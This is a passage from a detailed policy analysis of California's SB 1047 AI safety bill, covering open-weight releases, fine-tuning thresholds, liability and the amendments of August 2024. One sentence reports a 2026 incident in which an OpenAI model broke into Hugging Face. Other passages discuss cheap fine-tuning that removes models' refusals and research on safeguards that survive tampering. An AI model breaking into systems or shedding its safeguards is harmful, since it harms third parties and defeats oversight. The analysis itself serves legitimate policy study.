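| Original training | 13 trillion | 10^26 | $100 million |
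| Fine-tuning that transfers responsibility | 3.9 trillion | 3 × 10^25 | $30 million |
| Fine-tuning that may change behaviour | 200,000 | 1.5 × 10^18 | About $1.50 |

The original developer would have been responsible for any fine-tuning that cost between about $1.50 and $30 million. Committee staff, who were strengthening the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range.

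The comparison has limits. Staff warned that the leaked GPT-4 figures might not be entirely reliable. Also, fine-tuning on a few hundred thousand tokens may stop a model from refusing requests, but it is unlikely to teach the model advanced virology. Cheap fine-tuning is dangerous mainly because it exposes abilities the model already has, which the developer can look for before release.

Lowering the threshold alone would not have solved the problem. If responsibility had passed to the person fine-tuning the model after $1.50 of work, a hobbyist who adapted a covered model at home would have needed a safety protocol, an annual certificate and eventually an outside auditor. Wiener wanted to spare small companies, so the original developer had to remain responsible for the versions they made. In August lawmakers kept the computing threshold and added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost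 more than $10 million.

### What "full shutdown" covered

Many open-source developers feared that the bill would require a remote off switch in every copy of a model. The AI Alliance complained about an early draft that required developers to be able to halt a model and all its derivatives, even though developers lose control of a model once someone else downloads it.

The 5 June text limited the shutdown rule to machines controlled by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also exempted models supplied under a licence that the owner did not grant "on a discretionary basis" or negotiate separately. An ordinary open-source licence fits that description because anyone can accept it without asking, but few programmers would have realised this from the wording.

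The June amendments made it much clearer that the shutdown requirement covered only copies of a model "controlled by a developer". Committee staff explained that a company could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model. Meta would have needed to be able to switch off a covered Llama model on its own servers, but not on a start-up's.

In his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener wrote that he had never intended the shutdown rule to cover models outside the developer's control. He had already told AI developers in May, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024), that the rule was easier on open-source companies than on closed ones because it stopped applying once a company published its model. He was right, and the bill's text supported his claim by the time Sherman wrote on 25 June.

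But other duties did extend to copies that strangers had downloaded. On the most natural reading of the June text, they divided like this:

| Developer's duty | Copies it controlled | Copies others had downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Be able to shut them down | Yes | No |
| Protect them against theft, misuse and unsafe changes | Yes | No |
| Report safety incidents | Yes | No |
| Name tests showing that they pose no unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes |
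| Put reasonable safeguards in place before release | Yes | Yes |
| Withhold the model if they would pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes |

Meta would therefore have had to predict what people might do with a model before publishing it, but would not have had to police them afterwards. If someone found a cheap way to make the model dangerous a year after release, Meta would probably have had to stop offering it for download, because the bill prohibited making such a model available. It would not have had to track down existing copies.

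The AI Alliance had asked lawmakers to limit developers' duties to situations they controlled. The June amendments limited the shutdown rule in this way, but not the rule on releasing models. If they had limited both, a company with a dangerous model could have avoided the release rule by giving the model away instead of selling access to it.

### Why the problem was smaller for Google

Google kept its best models on its own machines. In 2026, Chan's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* still listed Google with OpenAI and Anthropic among the rivals that had not taken Meta's open approach. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model, the work usually happens on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect the training data and test the new version. SB 1047 would have given Google more duties for each copy than it would have given Meta for a downloaded one,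 but Google would have had the means to carry them out.

Google published the weights of Gemma, a family of smaller models. The largest in mid-2024 was a version of Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, which Google trained on 13 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. That gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 2% of the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have applied to this model.

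Meta was much closer to the threshold. In July 2024 it released a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, according to Understanding AI. That was less than half the threshold, but a successor trained with 2.7 times as many operations would have exceeded it.

### Wiener's and Lessig's replies

Wiener denied that the bill would amount to a ban on open-source AI. In his May letter he wrote that almost all open-source developers would have no obligations, including teenagers "tinkering with open model weights at home". Only the company that trained a very powerful original model would have to test it, and it would need safeguards only if it found a dangerous ability. He thought even the next generation of models would probably lack such abilities.

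This is a good answer for models that turn out to be harmless even after the developer has tried to make them harmful, but a weaker one for a model with a dangerous ability. A closed developer can add safeguards and release such a model anyway, but an open developer might have no lawful way to publish it, because its safeguards may not last. Wiener seems to have accepted this. He promised to protect open release "in the vast majority of cases", which implies exceptions.

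Some supporters thought the bill was meant to stop some releases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, told Understanding AI that if SB 1047 stopped a company from releasing a model, this was a sign that someone should have stopped it. His argument is persuasive for a model that could help kill thousands of people, but less clearly so for one that could help cause $500 million in damage through cyberattacks, which the bill also counted as a critical harm. A model that finds weaknesses in software can help defenders as well as attackers. Understanding AI compared developers to truck manufacturers, which could hardly certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb.

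An incident in 2026 showed how open models can help defenders. 观察者网's *扎克伯格：与中国相比，美国有个明显劣势* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, describes how an out-of-control OpenAI model broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Closed models restricted cybersecurity work, so Hugging Face had to defend itself with a Chinese open-weight model.

The bill did not say whether a developer could count such benefits in its favour. Courts usually weigh the usefulness of an activity when they decide whether its risks are unreasonable, so Meta could probably have made the argument. But it could not have been sure of winning, and Understanding AI expected a large company's lawyers to recommend the safe choice of keeping the weights private. This is the most convincing version of Meta's objection, because it depends only on the law being uncertain and Meta's lawyers being cautious.

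Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who supported the bill, argued that it would make open models safer and more attractive to the businesses that used them. In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, Lessig (2024) responded to members of Congress who had said that the bill would hold developers liable for other people's misuse and that "kill switches" would destroy the businesses built on open models. He replied that misuse alone would not make developers liable. When he wrote, at the end of August, the bill required developers to take reasonable care.

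Lessig compared the shutdown rule to a requirement that companies put circuit breakers in electrical grids. He thought a start-up would prefer a model that someone could shut down, because it might be sued if it built a product on an unreasonably dangerous one. He also noted that an open-source licence can disclaim liability for some financial losses but does not remove the general duty to take reasonable care.

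Lessig's circuit-breaker argument conflicts with his correct point that the shutdown rule covered only models the developer controlled. A start-up running its own copy of Llama would therefore have received no circuit breaker from Meta. The argument works better for a start-up that pays to use an open model on the developer's servers. Both kinds of start-up would have benefited from the required tests, since few could afford to examine a frontier model themselves.

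His claim that nothing in the bill would restrict access to open models was also too strong, because the release rule would have barred developers from publishing a model if doing so posed an unreasonable risk.

### Criticism from open-source developers

Some of the most useful criticism came from organisations that generally supported AI regulation. On 8 August 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener a joint letter. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a non-profit research group that trains and publishes its own models. All three had an interest in the outcome, especially Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models. But they praised the bill's public computing cluster and asked for changes instead of calling for the bill's defeat.

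They argued that the law should divide responsibility according to what each party could do. In their example, the maker of a word processor cannot provide assurance that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The analogy is only partly fair, because a kidnapper can write a note just as well by hand, while the bill addressed models that might give attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere.

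Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face had a stronger argument against the rule that developers must specify tests and results sufficient to show that derivatives were safe enough. They doubted that a developer acting in good faith could do this. Assembly staff had reached almost the same conclusion in June.

They also objected to the bill's definition of an open-source model as one that people could freely obtain, modify and redistribute. Many developers publish weights with some restrictions; Llama's licence, for example, required the largest companies to ask Meta for permission. A narrow definition could therefore have excluded the best-known open-weight models.

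A developer's main duties under the bill depended on computing and cost, whatever licence it chose, so the definition of open source did not change them. The definition did affect the bill's support for open source, which included an advisory committee. Wiener cited that committee as evidence of his good intentions. But its evaluation guidelines were for open models that could not cause critical harm, and the tax credits it was to study were for models the bill did not cover, so neither would have helped Meta publish a covered Llama model.

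### Safeguards that survive fine-tuning

Meta's objection would be much weaker if developers could build safeguards that others could not easily remove. Research on such safeguards has progressed since 2024, but not enough to meet all the requirements in the bill's June text.

*Deep Ignorance*, an August 2025 paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, including researchers at EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute, reports the best-known result. They removed text about dangerous biology from a model's training data before training began. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned, so a later user may be able to undo that training. Removing the text from the data leaves much less information for that user to recover.

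The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the full data and some on the filtered data, and compared them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge with further training on up to 300 million tokens of related text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

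Those 300 million tokens are 1,500 times the amount of fine-tuning that worried the Assembly's staff. But for the threshold-sized model in the earlier table, responsibility would have passed only after 3.9 trillion tokens, 13,000 times as many. A developer using this method in 2024 could have given a judge good evidence about cheap modifications but much less about expensive ones. This might have been enough, since someone able to spend millions of dollars on fine-tuning is a rarer threat than someone with $100.

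The method has other limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example by connecting it to a search tool. Filtering is also hard to apply to cyberattacks, because much of the knowledge needed to break into software is also needed to write and repair it. The models in the study were far smaller than those SB 1047 would have covered.

Claims that safeguards are durable also need careful checking. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues re-examined two earlier defences and found that small changes in how they ran the tests could make the defences fail. A developer that relied on a defence because it had passed one set of tests might have been badly wrong about how durable it was.

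Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that an outsider might achieve. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that this version remained less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk.

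This partly answers the Assembly staff's doubts, because a developer does not have to test every possible modification if it can make a serious attempt at the most dangerous one. An outsider might still find a better method later, but SB 1047 required only reasonable assurance. If the altered model turns out to be dangerous, however, the developer learns that it should not publish, and Meta's prediction comes true for that model.

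### Meta's release policy since 2024

In July 2024, a month after Sherman's letter, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued strongly that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power out of the hands of a few companies. He also had business reasons for favouring openness. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs, because suppliers standardised on them.

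Zuckerberg had become more cautious by July 2025, although Newsom had vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that month that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). Meta began its next generation of models by releasing the first Muse Spark model in April 2026 without publishing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

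Safety was not Meta's only reason for changing its strategy. Guancha (观察者网) reports that the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025 forced the change. Griffin and Wagner write in *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (2026) that Meta began to prioritise closed models it could charge people to use.

Meta partly reversed this policy in August 2026, when it published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay released the same day, Zuckerberg described a "balance of power as the foundation of safety" and argued against concentrating AI in a few institutions. But he promised only to "resume releasing some open source models soon", as quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. He also said Meta's independent directors would approve the safety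 criteria for releases and review whether models met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

On 15 October Meta published a much larger model, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company releases open models to bring the benefits of advanced AI to everyone and to help safety research across the field. Meta gave the model extra safety training because its weights would be public, and reported that it had met the thresholds for severe risks in its own framework. The licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use.

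Meta does not automatically publish the weights of its best model. In September it released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model at the time, without having decided whether to publish the weights, although it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. Whatever Meta's reasons, such a delay gives the company time to see how people misuse a model while it can still withdraw it.

The release of Muse Spark Open shows that a company can test a large model against severe risks, add safeguards and still publish it. SB 1047 would have required similar steps. But Meta decided for itself what its framework required, and under the bill the Attorney General could have challenged that judgment in court. Meta also did not say in its announcement how well the added safeguards survive fine-tuning, although it encouraged developers to customise the model. Under the June text, Meta would have had to address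 this before release.

### Did start-ups lose their free models?

Meta's retreat from open release in 2025 and early 2026 is a rough test of the last part of Sherman's argument, because it happened without SB 1047. American start-ups did lose access to leading American open models for a time. They still had free models to build on, but the best ones were Chinese.

Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Databricks, told The Markup in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. At the time, three of the six best open models were Chinese, according to a ranking he had helped create. The bill failed, but Chinese models took the lead anyway. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimated in October that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open models would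 have been better than the best Western one.

This shows that a company's decision to publish its models depends heavily on things besides regulation, such as how good the models are and whether it can make more money by keeping them closed. SB 1047 might still have done harm by making American companies fall behind sooner or further. In August 2026 Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). The barriers he complained about included limits on training data and on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

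Strong foreign models might also have made the bill easier on American developers. SB 1047 excluded harm from information the public could already get elsewhere. If a free Chinese model gave the same instructions as Meta's model, Meta could have argued that the exclusion applied. The argument would not have worked for an attack the model carried out itself, because the exclusion covered only information.

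Muse Spark Open might not have been a covered model under SB 1047's original threshold of 10^26 operations. It has 816 billion parameters but uses only 42 billion of them for each token. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, Meta would have had to train it on about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly 25 times as many as it used for the largest Llama 3.1. Later stages of training also count, but they would have had to add a great deal of computation to make up the difference. Understanding AI warned in 2024 that more efficient training might leave the bill with little to regulate. If this estimate is right, the bill with its original threshold would not have stopped Meta from publishing the strongest American open model of October 2026 or required Meta to test it.

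## Did the later drafts answer the objections?

Lawmakers rewrote much of SB 1047 in August 2024, answering some objections much better than others. They dropped the threat of perjury charges, cancelled the planned state office and limited fines to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They did much less about open-weight models, which were Meta's main concern, and nothing about Google's complaint that the bill would do little against known risks.

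The table compares the text the Assembly adopted on 20 June, as set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), with the enrolled bill, which both houses passed at the end of August. Google and Meta made only some of the objections in their own names, so the table also includes objections from their trade associations and from Anthropic.

| Objection | June text | Final text | Verdict |
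|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: developers must meet testing standards that do not exist | Before training, name tests and results that would provide reasonable assurance | Before training, name a testing procedure; before use or release, record the tests and results | Partly answered |
| Meta: developers are liable for harms they cannot prevent | Liability tied to "causing or enabling" a critical harm | Duty of reasonable care; the model must "materially" enable the harm | Partly answered |
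| Meta: companies will release fewer open models | Original developer responsible for fine-tunes below 3 × 10^25 operations | Same limit, and a fine-tune must also cost over $10 million before its maker takes over | Partly answered, mainly for people who fine-tune |
| Meta: state laws will fragment regulation | California's own rules | California's own rules, except where they conflict with federal law or contracts | Not answered |
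| Google: little protection against known risks | Critical harms only | Critical harms only | Not answered |
| Google and Meta: less AI innovation in California | Fines possible before any harm; uniform public prices | Fines only for harm or imminent danger; no pricing rule | Partly answered |
| Trade associations: criminal liability | Certificates under penalty of perjury | Signed statements without that penalty | Answered |
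| Trade associations: regulate uses instead of models | Duties based on computing and cost | Duties based on computing and cost | Not answered |
| Trade associations: intrusive checks on cloud customers | Operators identify customers and keep records | Same checks, with less personal data on corporate customers | Partly answered |
| Anthropic: no need for a Frontier Model Division | New division under a five-member board | No division; existing agency under a nine-member board | Partly answered |

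### Reasonable care in court

Under the June version, a developer's safety protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the company would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk. A court would have had to decide how much confidence the protocol justified, and commentators disagreed about how much was enough. The August version instead required precautions that met the developer's duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. A court would then have asked what a careful developer would have done in the same position, as in an ordinary negligence case.

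The final text listed four things for a court to consider:

- the quality of the developer's safety protocol;
- how faithfully the developer had followed it;
- how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models;
- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risk of critical harm.

In June, similar factors appeared only as guidance for model jury instructions, which the courts were free to reject. Lawmakers now put them in the statute as relevant but not conclusive considerations.

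The third factor would have given Google and Meta a reason to keep up with each other's precautions, but matching a rival would not have guaranteed a win in court. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios for weather reports, even though few tug companies supplied them. By the same reasoning, a court could have found that the whole AI industry was careless.

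If a developer had run the best available tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons and got an ambiguous result, the Attorney General could have argued under the June standard that the result gave no assurance. The August standard would have let the developer reply that nobody could have tested the model better. This was a real improvement for a company that, like Meta, worried that the tests were immature. The reply would not have ended the case, though, because a careful developer that cannot rule out a serious danger may have to add safeguards or delay the release.

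Lawmakers also relaxed the rule about naming tests in advance. Nathan Calvin, then a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that testing can be iterative and that a developer might be unable to specify its tests before training. The final text still required a testing procedure before training, but developers no longer had to name results that would prove a model safe enough. They had to record the specific tests and results before using or releasing the model, in enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

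This is the closest lawmakers came to answering Rob Sherman's complaint about "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". A developer could have complied without an agreed benchmark, but it would still have had to defend its own choice of tests in court.

Lawmakers kept the ban on releasing a dangerous model, with small changes. In June it applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. By August, they had changed this to "will cause or materially enable", which would have helped a company whose model had a dangerous ability but effective safeguards. But they did not add "reasonable care" to the ban itself, so a developer that missed a danger nobody could have found would still have had to persuade a court that the risk was not "unreasonable" at the time of release.

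### Fines and court orders before any harm

Under the June text, a developer that skipped its promised safety tests could probably have faced a fine even if nothing went wrong. The final version let the Attorney General seek a fine only if a developer's violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Fines applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026.

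The maximum fine also fell for many developers. The rates stayed at 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, but they now applied only to the cost of the computing used for training. For a company that spent $100 million on computing and $40 million on data and other non-labour expenses, the maximum for a first violation would have fallen from $14 million in the June draft to $10 million in the August one. The bill valued computing at market prices for cloud services, so Google could not have reduced its maximum fine by training on its own cheaper machines.

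The Attorney General could still have gone to court before a disaster, although Platformer described the amendments as removing the power to sue over negligent safety practices that early. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, read the final text as allowing an injunction, but no fine, against a developer that had failed to take reasonable care but had not yet caused or enabled a critical harm. A judge could therefore have ordered a company to run tests it had skipped, or to stop offering the model until it had run them.

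Calvin expected such orders to be rare because California courts generally grant injunctions only against a threat of irreparable injury. But the Attorney General may have faced a lower standard. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that when a public body is likely to win and the law it is enforcing expressly allows injunctions, courts presume that the possible harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant shows otherwise. The Attorney General could have relied on that presumption because SB 1047 expressly allowed injunctions.

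The June text protected developers better than the final bill in one respect, because it allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat. Lawmakers dropped that condition in August and left general law to govern injunctions. They also stopped listing shutdown and deletion as remedies, but they let courts order "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", which could have included both. The final bill also listed punitive damages, which California law reserves for malice, oppression or fraud.

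Anthropic had asked for less enforcement before harm occurred, and the later drafts largely granted this for fines. But courts could still order Google or Meta to withdraw a model, which was always a greater threat to them than a $10 million fine because it could have cost them far more.

### Perjury, the state office and audits

As late as July, the bill required developers to submit a certificate of compliance "under penalty of perjury", according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2024). The August amendments replaced it with a statement of compliance, which a chief technology officer or someone more senior still had to sign. Calvin wrote that the bill now imposed no new criminal liability, but that the statements came under existing law on giving false documents to public agencies. An executive who knowingly lied could therefore still have been in legal trouble, but one who honestly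 underestimated a model's risks had much less to fear. The amendments removed whatever basis there had been for the claim that developers could go to prison under SB 1047.

The later drafts eliminated the Frontier Model Division but moved its most important jobs to the existing Government Operations Agency, which would update the computing thresholds, issue safety guidance and make rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models remained to oversee that work. It grew from five members to nine, with new seats for experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One seat went to the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated, so a Google or Meta employee who owned shares in the company could not have taken it.

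From 2027 the agency could have changed the computing thresholds with the board's approval, but the $100 million minimum was fixed by statute. Under the June text, regulators were to aim for models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harm. By August the phrase was "significant risk", which would have let the agency cover more models.

The June draft would have required developers, starting in 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The final text would have required an independent audit every year from 2026, but developers would not have had to wait for a certificate. They would have lost some privacy, because they would have had to publish the auditor's report and their own safety protocol, redacted to protect trade secrets, confidential information and public safety. The Attorney General could have asked for the full versions.

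Two other changes made the bill stricter. The July text restricted commercial and public use but, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted, did not mention private use, so companies were unsure whether it covered models they ran in-house. The final text covered any use beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Google would therefore have had to assess a covered model even if it used the model only internally, for example to help its engineers write software.

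Lawmakers also widened the category of harm caused by models acting on their own. In June it covered conduct that would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. In August it covered any crime in California's Penal Code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if it caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Lawmakers narrowed the cyberattack category by requiring the model to carry out the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it.

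### What the $10 million threshold did

In the final text, someone who fine-tuned a covered model became a developer with duties of their own only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The June text had only the computing threshold. Calvin presented the cost threshold as protection for the open-source community, and it did give small companies a guarantee that no agency could remove.

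At 2024 prices, however, the dollar threshold would have changed almost nothing. At one dollar per 10^18 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so nobody could have reached the computing limit for less than $10 million. The dollar threshold would have mattered if computing fell to less than a third of that price, or if the agency lowered the computing limit after 2027. If the agency had lowered it to 10^24 operations, for example, a start-up could have reached that limit for $1 million and still had no duties, because it had spent less than $10 million.

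A second amendment dealt with models that had already been fine-tuned before their release. A company took on duties only if its own fine-tuning reached the full threshold, not counting computing that others had used. Calvin thought existing legal principles would stop people from evading the rule by splitting one large fine-tune among several companies.

Both changes helped people who built on Llama but did not reduce Meta's responsibility for the model. If the start-up had no duties, the original developer was usually the only company that did. It still had to plan for other people's modifications, take care over safeguards and withhold a model whose derivatives posed an unreasonable risk.

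The shutdown rule was the exception. The June text limited it to derivatives "controlled by a developer" but did not apply those words to the covered model itself. The final text applied them to both, so it clearly did not require Meta to be able to shut down copies that other people controlled. Developers also had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power company that depended on the model.

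### A $2 million fine-tune that ends in mass casualties

In their California Chamber of Commerce alert to Assembly members on 23 August, the trade associations complained that a third party might train a model on weapons data that the original developer had never used. In a similar hypothetical case, a company spends $150 million on computing to train a model and publishes the weights. A group then downloads the model, spends $2 million fine-tuning it on data from virology experiments and uses it to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people.

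The group would not have been a developer under the final text, so it would have had no duty to write a safety protocol, test its version or hire an auditor. At the same prices as before, $2 million buys 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifteenth of the computing limit, and the sum is also well below $10 million. The group's members would have committed murder, and their victims' families could have sued them, but SB 1047 would not have added to their criminal or civil liability.

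The company that trained the original model was the developer, and it owed reasonable care, which had three main parts. Its testing plan had to address what others might do to the model after release. It had to take reasonable care over safeguards before publishing the weights. And it could not publish the weights if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would materially enable a critical harm.

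The bill's final text defined one kind of derivative as a copy that someone had fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $2 million was not a derivative of that kind. That reading would have excluded nearly all the cheap modifications that worried the Assembly's staff in June and given Meta a good part of what it wanted.

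A court would probably have tried to avoid that result. Calvin described the $10 million figure as a test of who counted as a developer, and the trade associations still assumed that the original developer was responsible for other people's fine-tunes. The Attorney General could also have avoided the definition by arguing that the original model had materially enabled the attack, since the group could not have made its version without that model. The duty to plan for later modifications applied however little those modifications cost. Still, a developer's lawyers would have had a serious argument, and the Legislature could have prevented it with one clearer sentence.

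The next dispute would have been over "materially". Calvin explains that a developer was not responsible if its model had not helped because the attacker could have built a dangerous one just as easily from scratch. In this case the group spent $2 million to modify a model that had cost $150 million to train. Starting with that model saved the group a lot of money, so the developer would probably have lost this point unless an equally good model was already available for free.

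The company's liability would then have depended on what it did before release. Suppose it had spent $3 million trying to make its own model as dangerous as possible, including by training it on similar virology data, and had found that the model still gave experts little help. If the group later succeeded with a method that nobody had thought of, the company had probably taken reasonable care and so would not have been liable.

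If the company had checked only that the model refused dangerous requests, it would probably have been careless. Researchers already knew that cheap fine-tuning could remove such refusals, and a proper test would have cost about 2% of what the company had spent on training. The Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $15 million, damages for the victims and, if the conduct was bad enough, punitive damages.

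SB 1047 would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in return for access to the developer's products. Meta could still have banned weapons research in Llama's licence, but it could not have used the licence to make people who downloaded the model pay for Meta's own violations.

Sherman had complained that developers would be liable for situations they could not prevent. The final text answered that complaint better than the June text did, because a careful company would probably have won such a case. But a company whose tests found a real danger might still have been unable to publish the model, so Meta's prediction that the bill would discourage some open releases remained sound.

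### Cloud customers and prices

The rules for cloud companies mattered more to Google, which runs Google Cloud, than to Meta. The later drafts kept most of these rules, including the customer checks, the record-keeping and the shutdown capability.

Lawmakers did let operators collect less personal information, for example by asking a corporate customer for company contact details instead of a named employee's. They also capped fines for operators at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for a later one and a total of $10 million for related violations, which are small sums for Google.

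They also removed the rule that cloud companies and developers selling access to covered models must publish uniform prices. This would have benefited Google as a seller of both computing and access to Gemini. Calvin attributes the change to feedback from start-ups and larger companies but doesn't name any.

The trade associations kept criticising the customer checks, partly based on old wording. They told Assembly members that operators would have to predict whether a customer "intends to utilize the computing cluster to deploy a covered model". Lawmakers had replaced "deploy" with "train" in June. The difference matters because many businesses might want to run a very large model, but only a few can afford to train one. The associations repeated the outdated phrase to Newsom on 6 September, in the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024).

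### Whose requests shaped the changes

Wiener gave most of the credit to Anthropic, saying the amendments addressed "the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry" (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). He also mentioned his earlier changes for open-source developers. A New York Times report, reproduced in WebJosh's *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August*, described the changes more broadly, as concessions meant to appease critics such as OpenAI, Meta and Google.

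The two accounts are compatible, since Wiener could accept one company's proposals in the hope of softening the others' opposition. But the evidence for Anthropic's influence on the details is stronger. In July it had asked for less enforcement before harm occurred and for the removal of the Frontier Model Division, and lawmakers granted much of the first request and nearly all of the second. Meta's state policy manager had called the bill hard to fix only days before the amendments, and press accounts do not list specific changes requested by Meta or Google.

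Other changes had other sources. Trade associations had complained about criminal liability since the spring. In June, the Assembly's committee had arranged for further work on enforcement, whistleblowers and the bill's terms. Open-source developers had asked for clearer limits on who was responsible for a fine-tuned model, and the later drafts clarified the responsibility of the people doing the fine-tuning.

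There was also a political reason to compromise. Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the changes might make the bill more likely to pass. Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Appropriations Committee and had received Anthropic's letter, said lawmakers wanted rules that allowed some guardrails without stifling innovation. The Assembly approved the bill less than two weeks later.

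### How the companies reacted

When the amendments came out, Anthropic, which had helped to shape the bill's text, said only that it would review the new language. The following week its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amendments had greatly improved SB 1047 and that "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", as quoted in TechYes' *California sb 1047 ai safety bill passed state assembly governor newsom signature*. He added that Anthropic was not certain of this and still found some parts of the bill concerning or ambiguous.

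Anthropic's view of SB 1047 is good evidence that a company training frontier models could have tolerated the bill. It applies less well to Meta, which released its model weights, because Anthropic kept Claude on machines it controlled and so had few worries about outsiders modifying the weights. Google's position was more like Anthropic's, apart from its duties as a cloud operator. But keeping models closed did not guarantee support for the bill. OpenAI also sold access to closed models, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August to oppose it.

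Meta declined to discuss the amendments with the Los Angeles Times. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* contrasted Anthropic's contribution with Google's and Meta's disapproval. Google's formal position in July, "oppose unless amended", had implied that some changes would satisfy it. The August amendments lowered the fines and dropped the pricing rule and the new state office, but they did not refocus the bill on known risks, which was the weakness Google's letter had identified.

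The amendments did not win over the groups that had done much of the industry's public lobbying. TechNet, whose members included both companies, still wanted a veto. It was one of 14 organisations behind the September letter to Newsom, along with the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the National Venture Capital Association.

### Critics who wanted more

In August, the trade associations conceded that lawmakers had dealt with perjury and "the timing of training", but argued that most of their core concerns remained. By September they were calling the amendments changes "at the edges of the bill". They were right that their central demand had not been met, since SB 1047 still regulated models by computing and cost and placed its main duties on developers.

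Some of the associations' remaining complaints were weaker. They wrote that the definition of critical harm was broad enough to include automated phishing campaigns, in which software sends fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money. A campaign by a model acting with little supervision could have qualified, because the definition covered crimes that require intent, such as fraud. But the associations did not mention that the campaign would also have had to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

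They also asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not "totally eliminate" the chance that someone would misuse it to cause a critical harm. Under negligence law, it often can be. Carmakers sell cars knowing that some drivers will kill people with them, and courts ask whether the makers took sensible precautions. But courts had never applied this standard to a possible catastrophe involving a general-purpose model, so nobody could say in advance how much risk a judge would accept.

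Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, opposed the amended bill for a different reason. He told the Los Angeles Times that the changes seemed "more about optics than substance", and that they might appease a couple of leading AI companies but did little for universities and open-source developers. His criticism is too harsh for the whole package, because the new limits on fines and the end of the perjury penalty had real legal effects. It is fairer for open-source developers, who gained certainty about their own small projects, but the company that published the underlying model had almost the same responsibilities as before.

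Calvin wrote that CalCompute, the planned public computing cluster, would move to the University of California to support academic and open-source research. But researchers could not count on the cluster, because the final text made the CalCompute provisions depend on money from a future state budget.

The trade associations told Newsom that they would support an executive order or a bill the following year, perhaps one that built on new safety guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. They wanted California to follow national standards, and the August amendments did almost nothing to address that. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider federal guidance, but they would still have had to comply with California's law whether or not Congress passed its own.

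## Which objections survived in the veto and in later laws?

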